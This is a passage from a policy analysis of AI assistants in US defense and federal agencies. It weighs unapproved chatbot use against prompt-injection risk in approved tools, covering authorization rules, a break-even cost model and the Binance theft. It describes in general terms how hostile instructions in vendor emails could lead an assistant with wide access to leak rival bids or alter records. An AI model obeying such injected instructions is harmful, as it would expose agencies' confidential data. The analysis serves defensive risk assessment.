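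It also offers little evidence of how agencies punish unapproved use. DHS moved Gottumukkala to a job at its headquarters in February 2026, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). In MeriTalk's *Gottumukkala moves to new DHS role, Andersen named acting CISA director*, a senior official confirmed the move and praised his work. An ordinary employee who uploaded the same files without an exception might fare worse.

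### A study that would isolate the effect of restriction

To measure how much a restriction increases the use of unapproved chatbots, an agency could give randomly chosen offices a less restricted version of the same tool and compare their use of unapproved chatbots with that of the other offices. It should choose whole offices rather than individual staff, because colleagues share tools and tips. All the offices should have the same model, training and data rules, so that only the added function differs.

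The agency could make the test more informative by adding different functions in different offices. Some offices might get web search, which commercial chatbots also offer, while others might get permission for the tool to send email from the agency's account, which a chatbot on a personal account can't do. If staff use unapproved chatbots to get functions the approved tool lacks, adding web search should reduce unapproved use and adding email should hardly affect it. If both reduced it equally, staff might be responding to a tool that is more convenient overall. If neither reduced it, habit would seem the better explanation.

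Unapproved use is hard to measure. Network logs record visits to chatbot sites from agency computers but miss personal phones. Surveys can cover phones, but they rely on people disclosing their use, and in the global study of 48,000 people, 61 percent had avoided revealing when they used AI.

A list experiment can partly overcome staff's reluctance to admit using unapproved chatbots. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I worked past six o'clock last week", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I put work text into a personal chatbot account". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 percent have done it. No respondent has to admit it directly.

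This privacy requires a much larger sample. Suppose the agency wanted to detect a fall in unapproved use from 27 percent, the Thomson Reuters figure, to 22 percent. If people answered a direct question honestly, it would need about 1,200 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. With a list experiment, it would need about 25,000 per group, if people's counts have a standard deviation of about one. Choosing whole offices rather than individuals would raise both numbers.

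Few civilian agencies have that many staff to spare, but the Defense Department does, and it already plans to add features to ChatGPT Mil in stages. It could randomly choose which commands get each feature first, then compare them with the commands still waiting. If commands volunteered instead, those with the keenest AI users would probably go first, and those users may also be the most likely to have personal chatbot accounts.

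## Is unapproved use more dangerous than a less restricted approved tool?

Either can be more dangerous, depending on how much work users move out of the approved tool because of its restrictions. Pasting a document into a public chatbot may well be riskier than giving it to an approved tool with wide access. But only some tasks move to chatbots, and strict limits reduce the risk of every task that stays in the approved tool. No agency has published how many tasks move.

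### Small leaks and deliberate theft

If the contract specialist pastes a vendor's email into a chatbot on a personal account, the company that runs the chatbot has the email, which may include the vendor's prices. Nobody there is looking for the prices, so probably nothing happens. But the agency has no log of the exchange and can't get the text back. Automated warnings caught the acting CISA director's uploads to ChatGPT, but they wouldn't have caught a paragraph retyped on a personal phone. If hundreds of colleagues do the same every week, the company builds up a large collection of agency material, and nobody at the agency knows what is in it.

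A successful prompt injection of the approved assistant is probably much rarer than unapproved use, but it involves an attacker with a goal. If the assistant has wide access, the attacker can take all the rival bids at once or alter the agency's records. However, the agency has a better chance of working out what happened, provided it logs the assistant's searches and messages.

Small leaks can also turn into a large one, because the leaked data collects in one place. *Large Language Models*, an article by the Air Force lawyer DeLaCerda, gives the example of DeepSeek. Soon after the Chinese chatbot's US launch in January 2025, researchers found a security gap that exposed more than a million records to the public, including what users had typed. There is no public report that these records included prompts from the Pentagon staff who tried DeepSeek that winter, but the department had no control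 over whether they did.

Staff who install an unapproved agent can face both dangers at once. A hidden instruction in a vendor's email works on that agent too, and the agent may be able to open whatever its user can. The agency's filters and permission rules don't apply to it, and the agency may have no record of what the agent did.

An approved tool can also leak information without any attacker. DeLaCerda points out that each service's legal corps includes prosecutors and defense attorneys who work on the same cases. If a tool trained on their prompts, or drew on them to answer other users, one side might learn the other's strategy. In a community that small, this could do more damage than a public release. Authorization for CUI allows a system to hold the material, but it doesn't allow every colleague with an account to see it. An agency that widens its tool's access therefore has to check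 what each user may read.

### Rules on CUI and non-public code

The Defense Department's basic rule on CUI, DoDI 5200.48 (March 2020), requires staff to do government business involving CUI only on the department's own IT systems or on approved contractor systems. DeLaCerda explains that anyone whose prompt contains CUI must therefore use a language model the department has authorized for it. A commercial chatbot doesn't qualify, even with excellent privacy terms, so a military lawyer could send it a prompt that meets the legal profession's rules on client confidentiality but breaks the CUI rule.

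If the specialist pastes a bid marked as CUI into a personal chatbot account, that breaks the rule even if the company deletes the bid an hour later and no one is harmed. A count of violations would therefore overstate the damage. It would also miss some risky behaviour, because unclassified material that isn't CUI can still help an adversary. The Navy's 2023 guidance recommends against using commercial models for any operational purpose, even without CUI.

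Some staff try to stay within the rules by removing sensitive details from their prompts. DeLaCerda gives two reasons why this is unreliable. The line between protected and unprotected information is often unclear, so people will sometimes get it wrong. Leaving out specific facts also makes the answer less useful, which tempts users to put them back in. The specialist might start with "a vendor is late", get a generic letter, and then add the contract number, the part and the reason the unit needs it urgently.

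The department has had a separate rule for software since September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a 37-page instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed on 31 August. It bars staff from putting non-public code into generative AI services that are outside the department's systems or unapproved. The ban also covers configuration scripts, infrastructure definitions, schematics and documentation. Such material can show an attacker how a system is built and where it might be weak, so pasting one file could be more dangerous than pasting many letters.

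The same instruction encourages developers to use AI, which it calls "a significant force multiplier". It treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Software teams must also record which models and versions they used. A developer who secretly gets code from a personal chatbot account must either leave that record incomplete or admit the violation. If the record is incomplete and somebody later discovers that the model tends to write a certain flaw, the department won't know to check that developer's code.

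Unapproved use can also break record-keeping rules. If a specialist works out the reasons for a contract decision in a personal chatbot account, the agency may have to preserve that conversation but has no copy of it.

### What chatbot companies keep and train on

The harm a pasted document could do to an agency depends partly on the account used. The company may store the text, which employees, hackers or a foreign government might then obtain, and may also train later models on it. A model trained on the specialist's prompt could in theory repeat it to a stranger. DeLaCerda adds that companies often reduce this risk by doing much of the training before the public can use the model.

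The terms for personal accounts differ between companies and can change quickly. DeLaCerda reports that, as of March 2025, OpenAI let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, while Anthropic trained only on the prompts of users who opted in. That August, Anthropic announced new terms that required people with personal accounts to choose whether to allow training on their chats. It would keep the chats for up to five years if they allowed it and for 30 days if they didn't. The change did not apply to business or government accounts.

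Turning off training also doesn't stop a company from storing the text, so an employee who has changed that setting may feel safer than they are. With an approved tool, the agency can settle both training and storage by contract instead of relying on each employee's settings. Harper reports that, for software development, defense officials want contractual guarantees that companies won't share government data and prompts or use them to train models outside the department. Such a guarantee removes much of the risk that comes from the provider, but it doesn't reduce the risk of injection, since an attacker who hijacks the tool isn't bound by the contract.

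### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one step involved the company's own AI tool. Binance's published account doesn't support the idea that this was prompt injection, though Landymore (2026) could suggest it by calling the tool "hijacked" in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*.

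*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes two attacks on Binance engineers. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for the company's cryptocurrency wallets clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a doctored copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September, they put a second engineer through a fake job interview with a coding "assignment" that infected that engineer's work computer.

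On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, through which they compromised the first engineer's computer and that of a third engineer. On the first engineer's computer they found a token, a stored credential that let them deploy software. Nine days later they logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials and ran the script that began emptying the wallets. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), Binance froze about $2.85 billion in assets, but the unauthorized transfers went on for nearly four hours.

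So the attackers already controlled an employee's computer when they reached the AI tool. They could presumably give it orders as the employee would, without hiding instructions in a document. Binance hasn't explained what the tool does or how it gave the attackers access to two more machines, so an injection at that step remains possible. But nobody has reported one, so the theft shouldn't count as an example of damage from injection.

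The Binance case is better evidence about wide access. If the second engineer had no authority over colleagues' computers, the tool could do more than the person using it, which AC-6(8) forbids in federal systems. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the victim's AI tool was new. The other steps relied on familiar weaknesses, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. Narrowing that permission might have prevented the theft without making the AI tool less useful.

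The theft is also relevant to shadow AI because the first engineer received the doctored program while trying to install a popular AI coding tool, according to Landymore. It isn't clear whether Binance had approved the coding tool. But employees who look for AI software through search advertisements can install malware, which can do harm beyond exposing what they choose to paste.

### A break-even calculation

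An agency can compare the two dangers by asking how many tasks would have to move to unapproved tools before strict limits did more harm than good. The figures below are invented because no agency has published real ones.

Suppose staff bring 1,000,000 tasks a year to an approved tool, and one injection succeeds per 100,000 tasks. Each successful injection does $500,000 of damage if the tool has wide access and $50,000 if it has strict limits. Each task that moves to a public chatbot has a 2 percent chance of causing a disclosure that costs $2,000.

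With wide access, no tasks move, and the ten successful injections cost $5,000,000 a year, or $5 per task. Under strict limits, injections cost 50 cents for each task that stays, while each task that moves costs 2 percent of $2,000, or $40. If *m* is the share of tasks that move, the yearly cost under strict limits is:

1,000,000 × (1 − *m*) × $0.50 + 1,000,000 × *m* × $40 = $500,000 + $39,500,000 × *m*

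The two policies cost the same when this equals $5,000,000:

$39,500,000 × *m* = $4,500,000, so *m* = 4.5 ÷ 39.5 ≈ 0.114

Strict limits therefore cost less than wide access only if fewer than about 11.4 percent of tasks move to unapproved tools. They save $4.50 on each task that stays and lose $35 on each task that moves, since a moved task costs eight times as much as one done with the wide-access tool. Roughly eight tasks have to stay to offset each one that moves.

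If a disclosure costs $20,000 instead, each moved task costs $400. The yearly cost under strict limits becomes $500,000 + $399,500,000 × *m*, and the break-even share falls to 4.5 ÷ 399.5, or about 1.1 percent. The table below shows how much other changes to the first example would move it:

| Change to the first example | Share of tasks that must move before strict limits stop paying |
|---|---|
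| None | 11.4% |
| A disclosure costs $20,000 | 1.1% |
| One injection succeeds per 1,000,000 tasks | 1.1% |
| Each moved task has a 0.5 percent chance of a disclosure | 47.4% |
| Moved tasks go to an unapproved agent, which adds $5 of injection damage per task | 10.1% |

The third row matters because newer models resist more injections. As fewer injections succeed, strict limits prevent less damage, and less displacement is needed to cancel out their benefit. The fourth row could describe an office where staff mostly take public material to chatbots, like the DHS analyst who summarised public reports. If the average cost of a moved task fell to $5, strict limits would have a net benefit even if nearly every task moved.

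The injected agent makes little difference in this example only because a moved task already costs $40. Injection could account for most of the danger of unapproved use where disclosures cost little and agents have wide access.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out the cost of blocked tasks that don't move to a chatbot, which somebody usually has to do by hand. Suppose strict limits block 30 percent of tasks, and each one left to staff takes ten extra minutes at $1 a minute, while tasks that move to a chatbot take no extra time. The average cost per task under strict limits is then 35 cents for injections, $40 × *m* for disclosures and $10 × (0.30 − *m*) for the extra work, which comes to $3.35 + $30 × *m*. This reaches $5 when 5.5 percent of tasks move, about half the original break-even share.

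If each blocked task took 16 extra minutes, strict limits would do more harm than wide access even if nobody used an unapproved chatbot. An agency that worries only about shadow AI could therefore overlook the greater harm from blocked tasks. Some of that harm is hard to measure in minutes. DeLaCerda suggests that as language models become more common and capable, military lawyers will have to consider whether refusing to use them breaches their duty to represent clients competently.

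The calculation also uses average damage, which can obscure the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose one in every thousand successful injections of the wide-access tool costs $1 billion, the others still cost $500,000, and strict limits prevent the disaster completely. The average damage per injection rises to about $1.5 million, or $15 per task, and about 37 percent of tasks would have to move before strict limits stopped saving money. With ten successful injections a year, the agency should expect a disaster about once a century. Ten years without one would give it almost no evidence of whether the true chance was one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

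The Binance theft shows that an intrusion can cost billions, but not that prompt injection is likely to cause such a loss. An agency whose tool can reach weapons designs or the names of informants has more reason to plan for the worst case than one whose tool answers questions about travel claims. The average loss is a poor guide for the first agency, because some of the losses it could suffer are too severe for later savings to offset.

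The harm from chatbot disclosures can be extreme too. If 10 percent of the tasks moved to a single provider, that company could hold text from 100,000 tasks a year, and a security gap like DeepSeek's might expose all of it at once. Together, the prompts could also reveal things that no single prompt would. For example, a year of requests to reword orders for spare parts might show which aircraft a base is struggling to keep in the air. The $2,000 figure assumes that each disclosure causes harm separately, so it could be far too low.

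The calculation also wrongly attributes all unapproved use to the limits. Some people use a personal chatbot out of habit and would continue whatever the approved tool could do. Suppose 20 percent of tasks go to public chatbots under strict limits, but 12 percent would go there even if the tool had wide access. Only the other 8 percent moved because of the limits. In the first example, strict limits would then cost about $8.4 million a year and wide access about $9.2 million. An agency that compared the full 20 percent with the break-even share of 11.4 percent would mistakenly loosen the limits.

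Agencies can also reduce displacement without changing the tool's access. If 15 percent of tasks would move to unapproved tools under strict limits, and none with wide access, the limits would cost about $6.4 million a year, compared with $5 million for wide access. If blocking chatbot sites and training staff cut that share to 7.5 percent, the cost of the limits would fall to about $3.5 million. The agency could then spend up to $1.5 million a year on these measures before strict limits cost more than wide access. Blocking may push some people onto their phones, so a fall in chatbot visits from agency computers wouldn't prove that the measures had worked.

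Training will also do little to uncover past disclosures if staff are afraid to admit them. In The Jerusalem Post, Segal describes the same problem with fake job interviews, where employees who suspect that they ran something malicious can't report it without revealing that they were looking for another job. Segal proposes that employers promise in advance not to punish people who report it. An agency could make a similar promise to staff who have pasted CUI into a chatbot. Their reports would help the agency limit the damage and give it a first real estimate of how often tasks moved to unapproved tools expose important information.

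## How does an authorizing official weigh usefulness against injection risk?

Federal rules require an authorizing official to balance security against the agency's mission, so a tool's usefulness should count. But the official must receive detailed evidence about security, while evidence about usefulness is optional. The official is also accountable for accepting the risk of an attack, and the procedure holds nobody accountable for work the tool can't do or for what staff paste into a personal chatbot.

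### From evidence to decision

The procedure comes from NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets out the military version.

The official starts shaping the tool well before the formal decision. Before developers put any safeguards in place, the official reviews a security plan that lists the controls and describes how they will work. NIST explains that by approving the plan, the official agrees to that set of controls. If the plan for the contracting assistant turns off sending, the developers will build it that way, and everyone in later steps can treat the missing function as settled.

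An assessor then checks whether the controls work as intended and meet the security and privacy requirements. For the assistant, this would include checking that it can't send mail, but not whether contract specialists can still do their jobs with it.

The authorization itself has five steps:

1. The system owner, who is responsible for the tool, assembles a package. It contains the security and privacy plans, the assessor's report, an executive summary and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The authorizing official can ask for additional information.
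2. The authorizing official determines how much risk the system poses, based on the threat, the system's vulnerabilities, the likelihood of an attack and its impact. A senior official who oversees risk across the agency may add information, for example about how important the work is that the system supports.
3. The authorizing official decides how to respond to each risk. The main choices are to reduce it or accept it, and nobody else can accept it.
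4. The authorizing official approves the system or refuses. An approval comes with terms and conditions. It also has an end date, unless the agency monitors the system closely enough to keep reassessing the risk.
5. The authorizing official reports the decision, and any serious weaknesses, to the agency's leaders.

The third step is hard to apply to prompt injection because nobody can set a date for fixing it. A system owner can promise to install a missing server update by March, but with prompt injection the official has to accept the weakness or have functions removed. NIST doesn't require a planned fix for an accepted weakness, but the agency must keep the weakness on record and watch for changes that make it more dangerous.

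The Defense Department has been changing its version of the procedure. In September 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced a five-phase "Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct". MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that officials had vowed for months to "blow up" the old framework, and describes the new one as its replacement. The new construct still includes the formal decision. A chart in the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* places the old authorization step in the new fourth phase, "Onboard".

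### What the Defense Department's AI guide recommends

The Department of Defense's chief information officer has issued advice on applying the procedure to AI in the *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, whose second version appeared in July 2025. Military organizations can choose which of its recommendations suit a particular system, but they can't skip authorization.

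The guide barely addresses prompt injection. It lists "injection attacks" as one of 23 threats to a deployed AI system, without defining them, and never uses the term "prompt injection". Security staff have long used "injection" for attacks on databases, so a reader can't be sure that the guide means hostile instructions in an email. The guide also gives one general remedy for all 23 threats, a combination of configuration control, identification requirements, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. Most of this would do nothing about the vendor's email in the contracting example, because the vendor is allowed to write to the office and the assistant is supposed to read what arrives.

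The guide's list of recommended controls is more helpful. Least privilege (AC-6) is a priority for both the model and the "infrastructure layer", the computing environment that hosts it. AC-4, which governs where information may flow, is also a priority for both. AC-4 could matter more for the contracting assistant, which can leak a rival's prices even with only the specialist's own access. A rule about where those prices may go could prevent the leak. But the guide doesn't explain how to apply either control to a model that reads mail.

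The guide lists AC-6(8), which stops software from running with higher privileges than its user, as a priority for developing an AI system but not for deploying one. This omission is odd because an assistant acts on behalf of staff after it is deployed. Other department rules may still require the control at that stage.

The guide makes connections to other systems burdensome for a different reason. An authorization covers everything inside a boundary that the agency draws around the system. If the AI system exchanges data with anything outside that boundary, the two sides need a written agreement describing the interaction. If other offices run the mail server, the contract database and the delivery records, the contracting office might need three agreements before its assistant could handle the late-delivery request. A project team in a hurry has a reason to leave those connections out,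 even if the authorizing official would have approved them. This could help explain why Schaeffer's agent on GenAI.mil couldn't search email, although nobody has said so publicly.

The guide doesn't set an acceptable success rate for injections. Each organization decides how much risk it will tolerate, and the guide says there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough, so two officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

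### The contracting assistant comes up for approval

Suppose the contracting office wants its assistant to read vendors' mail, search the contract files and send replies. The assessor plants hostile instructions in 1,000 test emails, and the assistant obeys 3 of them. (These figures are invented.)

Attacks succeeded 0.3 percent of the time in the test, but with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.06 to 0.9 percent. The rate also applies only to attacks like the ones tested. To estimate the likelihood of a leak, the official also needs to know how many hostile emails will arrive. At a rate of 0.3 percent, 10 hostile emails a year would mean one successful attack in about 33 years, while 1,000 would mean three a year. The office probably has no good count of hostile emails, so the official has to guess, and that guess affects the estimate far more than the test result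 does.

The impact of an injection depends on what the assistant can do. If it can send mail, an injection could make it leak rival bids, and one such leak could force the office to run the competition again.

The official could respond in at least four ways:

| Decision | Main injection risk the official accepts | Work left to the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None from this tool | All of it |
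| Approve a read-only assistant | Staff act on a false answer | Addressing and sending replies, updating records |
| Approve an assistant that prepares drafts | Staff send a harmful draft without noticing | Checking and sending replies, updating records |
| Approve an assistant that sends replies, with conditions | A vendor's email extracts rival bids | Updating records |

For the late-delivery notices, the third choice looks best because nothing reaches a vendor until the specialist sends it. If the office mainly wants automatic acknowledgements, the official must decide whether to let the tool send messages. The official could then attach conditions, including technical ones such as limits on recipients.

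The documentation requirements favour restricted tools. According to the guide, if scans find a serious weakness that nobody can fix before deployment, the official must either refuse the system or justify approving it in writing and note the remaining risks. If officials treat a successful injection the same way, they would have to write such a justification to approve an assistant that sends mail, but they could approve a read-only assistant without explaining what work it can't do.

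The procedure also makes a restriction easy to forget. The Defense Department issues an "Authorization to Operate with Conditions" when a system's owner has skipped steps or lacks adequate evidence. The weaknesses go on the list of planned fixes, so somebody has to return to them. A read-only assistant may need no conditions, because its plan never included sending messages. The missing function then appears on no list and has no review date, so the office could still be doing that work by hand years later, after models have become much more resistant to injection.

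### What the official answers for

The rules let an official consider mission benefit. NIST calls balancing security and privacy with mission and business needs "paramount" to an acceptable decision. Officials must consider harm to the agency's mission and functions as well as to its assets. An official who allowed sending because vendors were waiting weeks for answers would be following the rules. In the Defense Department's guide, a system's mission is also one of the factors that shape an official's tolerance for risk.

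The risk of not fielding a function is harder to include in this decision, because NIST asks the official to determine the risk that comes from operating or using the system. If the specialist pastes a bid into ChatGPT because the assistant is too limited, the harm results from a restriction on the system but happens outside it. NIST allows the official to treat this as a mission need or as "other relevant information", but nobody has to raise it.

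A tool that does very little could still meet the three standard aims of computer security, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Department of Defense notes in its guide that AI systems have availability requirements because they can give troops timely information, and it defines availability as timely and reliable access to information. A function that the assistant never had can't become unavailable, so leaving it out wouldn't count as a failure of availability.

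Shadow AI also falls outside the authorization boundary. The agency may block chatbot sites and discipline staff who use them, but those measures are separate from the decision about the assistant. When the specialist takes work to a personal account, the assistant's authorization package doesn't have to change. Its injection record may even improve, since it handles fewer hostile emails. In the previous section's break-even calculation, an official who counted only injection damage would choose strict limits no matter how many tasks moved to chatbots.

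An authorizing official is also easier to hold responsible for a leak than for lost work time. The official can't delegate the acceptance of risk and remains accountable for it while the system runs, so investigators will know who accepted the risk if the assistant leaks a rival's prices. If forty specialists each lose an hour a week because the assistant can't send mail, the loss can't be traced to a decision and probably isn't recorded. The guide also states that authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although measures of performance should inform their decisions.

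This argument is based on how the rules assign responsibility, not on evidence of how officials behave. An official who also runs the contracting office would be directly affected by the lost work. Before deciding, every official must consult the senior official who oversees risk across the agency, and that person is well placed to raise shadow AI. Defense officials have also approved Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for CUI, so caution hasn't kept language models out of the department. If the incentives matter, they are more likely to affect what an approved tool can access than whether the department approves one.

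Officials could correct some of the imbalance without changing the rules, because NIST lets them ask for more information. The system owner could add a page estimating how many requests a restricted assistant would fail to complete, how long staff would take to do that work by hand, and how often agency computers visit chatbot sites. Some of these estimates would be poor, but the official would at least have to consider the drawbacks of a restriction before signing, and whoever renewed the authorization could check the estimates against what had happened.

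### The January 2026 strategy memo

Political leaders in the Defense Department have also tried to discourage delay. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the department's AI strategy in a 9 January memo to senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). He listed ATOs among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, testing, contracting and hiring. He told officials to approach risk tradeoffs as if the country were at war.

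Hegseth also wanted staff to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly. The Board can waive requirements not set by statute and refer other obstacles upward for immediate resolution. GenAI.mil is one of seven "pace-setting projects" whose leaders must show progress every month. Another covers agents for office work.

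The memo's most quoted claim is that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth doesn't define "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend, but in a memo about bureaucracy it could also mean agreement among offices. Prompt injection fits only the first meaning, and only loosely. Hegseth tells officials to favor speed, but he doesn't clearly instruct them to accept injection risk.

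Hegseth defended the approach in a speech that month at SpaceX's site in Texas. Barriers to data sharing, authorization, testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences," he said, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Treating these barriers as risks addresses a weakness in the procedure. If an official takes an extra six months to approve a tool, the package doesn't have to describe how the delay affected the people waiting for it.

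The memo could change what officials decide as well as how quickly. For instance, Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to measure how much staff use AI systems and how those systems affect the mission, and to base future funding mainly on the results. A good measure of mission impact would finally give officials evidence about usefulness, but usage is easier to count and is a poor guide to usefulness.

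Pressure for speed could also make tools more limited. A team that has to launch a model within 30 days can save time by leaving out connections to mail and records, each of which may need its own agreement and tests. The team would meet the target, but the contract specialist's new model still couldn't open the mailbox. But the memo also makes it harder to keep data from AI projects, because an office that denies a data request from the department's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. If this brings more data to GenAI.mil, its tools will become more useful, and a successful injection could expose more.

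The 30-day target can also make the evidence out of date. Under the guide, adding a model to an approved system usually doesn't require a new authorization, although a change in the level of risk should. The official may therefore have approved the assistant based on injection tests of a model that staff no longer use. The new model may be safer, since GPT-6 Astra resisted Gray Swan's attacks much better than its predecessor. But the official can't assume that every new model will be safer with the same tools, so someone has to repeat the tests.

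It isn't clear how much the Board can change. Federal law requires agencies to protect their systems, but much of the authorization procedure comes from NIST guidance and the department's own instructions. The Board can probably waive parts of the department's instructions. If it waived the injection test for the contracting assistant, the official would have to approve the assistant with less evidence or refuse and risk a complaint to the deputy secretary. The memo doesn't specify who would be responsible for a leak in that case, and it doesn't require the Board to publish its waivers.

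Orders from senior officials don't always speed up deployment, either. In the January speech, Hegseth said Grok would join GenAI.mil later that month, but it arrived on 31 August. The department hasn't said how much of the delay was due to authorization.

### Section 1512 and the next defense bill

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defense act, became law on 18 December 2025, three weeks before the memo. It gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for its AI systems. The policy must cover "adversarial prompt injection", data leakage, jailbreaks and other threats. It must also include standards for testing and monitoring, and training for staff.

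The same section required the department to report to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026 on, among other things, the cybersecurity risks of both authorized and unauthorized AI software. An authorizing official could use that comparison when deciding how tightly to restrict a tool. But Congress didn't ask why staff use unauthorized software or what work the authorized tools can't do, so even a thorough report might not show whether restrictions cause shadow AI.

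It is unclear whether the department has met either deadline. The law doesn't require the department to publish the report, so the committees could have a copy that the public hasn't seen. The department's chief information officer signed an instruction on AI-assisted software on 31 August, but it covers only software development, so it doesn't appear to be the missing policy.

Congress also wanted faster approvals. Another section of the act sets mandatory timelines for authorizing officials who review cloud systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). AFCEA's *FY26 NDAA Highlights Cybersecurity* reports that the act also calls for an expedited review of software and hardware seeking an ATO. Under the same law, then, some officials have to pay more attention to prompt injection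 and have less time to do it.

The next defense bill would continue the moves toward both faster authorization and stricter security. In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed text for the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The text would write the memo's 30-day goal into law for AI systems on shared platforms such as GenAI.mil and streamline their authorization. It would also require the department to set up security testing for these systems, including tests by people acting as attackers, and to follow the policy on prompt injection. The Barrier Removal Board could probably no longer waive such testing altogether if the law required it. Congress may have changed the text since May.

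The subcommittee also proposed an incident reporting program that would require the department to record cases in which an AI system caused unintended security harm, as well as near misses. The department couldn't punish people merely for reporting in good faith, and it would send Congress yearly totals from 2027 to 2031. The totals would include a case in which the contracting assistant sent a vendor a rival's prices, or one in which a specialist caught the message before it went out. After a few years, officials could better estimate how often injections succeed in real use.

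The department would have no matching count of shadow AI. The program covers AI systems within the department, so a specialist who pasted a bid into a personal chatbot account would probably not appear in it. The proposed speed figures have a similar gap, because the department would measure how quickly it approves and deploys a system but not what the system can do. Officials could have good data on injections and approval times and still have to guess how much a restriction limits useful work or increases shadow AI.

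### Oversight as a "blocker"

*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 article on federal procurement, criticizes the memo, arguing that Hegseth treats speed and oversight as a zero-sum choice and so turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". The ordinary procedure requires a package and an assessment for every system, however urgent it is and whoever wants it, but the memo lets a project leader with enough support ask the Board to remove a requirement. The article also warns that retirements, buyouts and job cuts have reduced the staff who oversee government purchases. That would leave fewer people able to judge when a waiver is safe.

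The critics of waivers have the better argument here, because officials can treat delay as an operational risk, as Hegseth does, without waivers. NIST already tells officials to weigh mission needs, so an official could include the risk of delay in the decision and approve the assistant sooner on that basis. The record would show what the official knew and why the benefit seemed worth the risk. With a waiver, the official might never get the evidence needed to make that comparison.

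Even so, some waivers may be harmless. If one defense organization has already tested an assistant, a second may learn little from repeating the tests. The department's own guide encourages officials to reuse each other's evidence if they check that it fits the new use. This check matters for injection because officials can learn little about an assistant that reads vendors' mail from tests of one that answers questions about travel policy, which outsiders don't write. Whether the Board does more good than harm will depend on which requirements it waives.

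A different objection concerns the staff who use the tools. In *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Foreign Policy In Focus), Michael Aaron Cody argues that chatbots become so ordinary that people stop thinking about what they type into them, and that accreditation can't predict how millions of users will behave. He points to military enthusiasts who posted restricted material on the forums of the video game War Thunder to win arguments about weapons. Cody is warning about what may happen, and he doesn't cite a breach involving GenAI.mil.

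If Cody is right, staff who get used to pasting documents into GenAI.mil at work might also become more relaxed about pasting them into a personal account at home. That would weaken a common argument for approving tools quickly, which is that an approved chatbot will draw staff away from unapproved ones. Making the approved tool read-only wouldn't prevent the habit, because it comes from using a chatbot and has little to do with what the chatbot can access.

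Some security specialists say agencies don't have to choose between speed and oversight. In a March 2026 public comment, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, lists indirect prompt injection among the dangers of agents but argues that agencies should ask how to deploy agents safely, because the benefits are too large to forgo (FDD, 2026). It wants agencies to build in transparency and auditability from the start instead of adding them later for compliance. A good log of what the assistant read and sent would make it easier for an authorizing official to approve a function on trial and withdraw it if something went wrong.

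Somebody has to read those logs, though, so the staffing problem matters even to people who favour speed. Capable reviewers can help an official find out whether a connection to the mail server is safe enough for a particular office. Without them, an official facing a deadline can either approve the connection with little evidence that it is safe or leave it out. Leaving it out is safer for the official, who is held responsible for a leak but not for the lost work.

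## Can a tool be made more useful without giving up the protection?

A tool can be allowed to do some of the lost work without giving up the protection. An official can let it send messages or change records only where an outsider's text can't influence what it does, rather than everywhere or not at all. Few designs of this kind have been tested on anything like an agency's work. The most common compromise, asking a person to approve each action, probably stops far fewer attacks than an official would expect.

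### Permissions for one task at a time

An agency can give the assistant a permission when a task needs it and withdraw it afterwards. If the contract specialist asks it to send late-delivery notices, the assistant gets contract search and email. For a summary, it gets only search, so a hostile instruction in a vendor's file can't make it send anything. The risk returns whenever a task requires the assistant to both read vendors' text and send email.

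Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested task-based permissions on requests from an invented company. A small language model predicted which of 15 permissions each request needed, within limits set for each department. Noyan weighted the permissions from 1 to 3 by how dangerous they were. Department limits alone removed 27.9 percent of the weighted total, and adding the predictions raised that to 84.4 percent.

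The small model also withheld a permission the task needed in 21 of 100 test requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 11, but it granted unneeded permissions in 42, compared with 23 for the small model. Noyan had set a target beforehand that fewer than 10 percent of tasks should lose a needed permission, and neither model met it. An office with a read-only tool might still gain from such a system, since it would restore many tasks that end in a message. But an office whose tool already has every permission its staff use would lose about a fifth of its tasks, unless someone restored the missing permissions on request.

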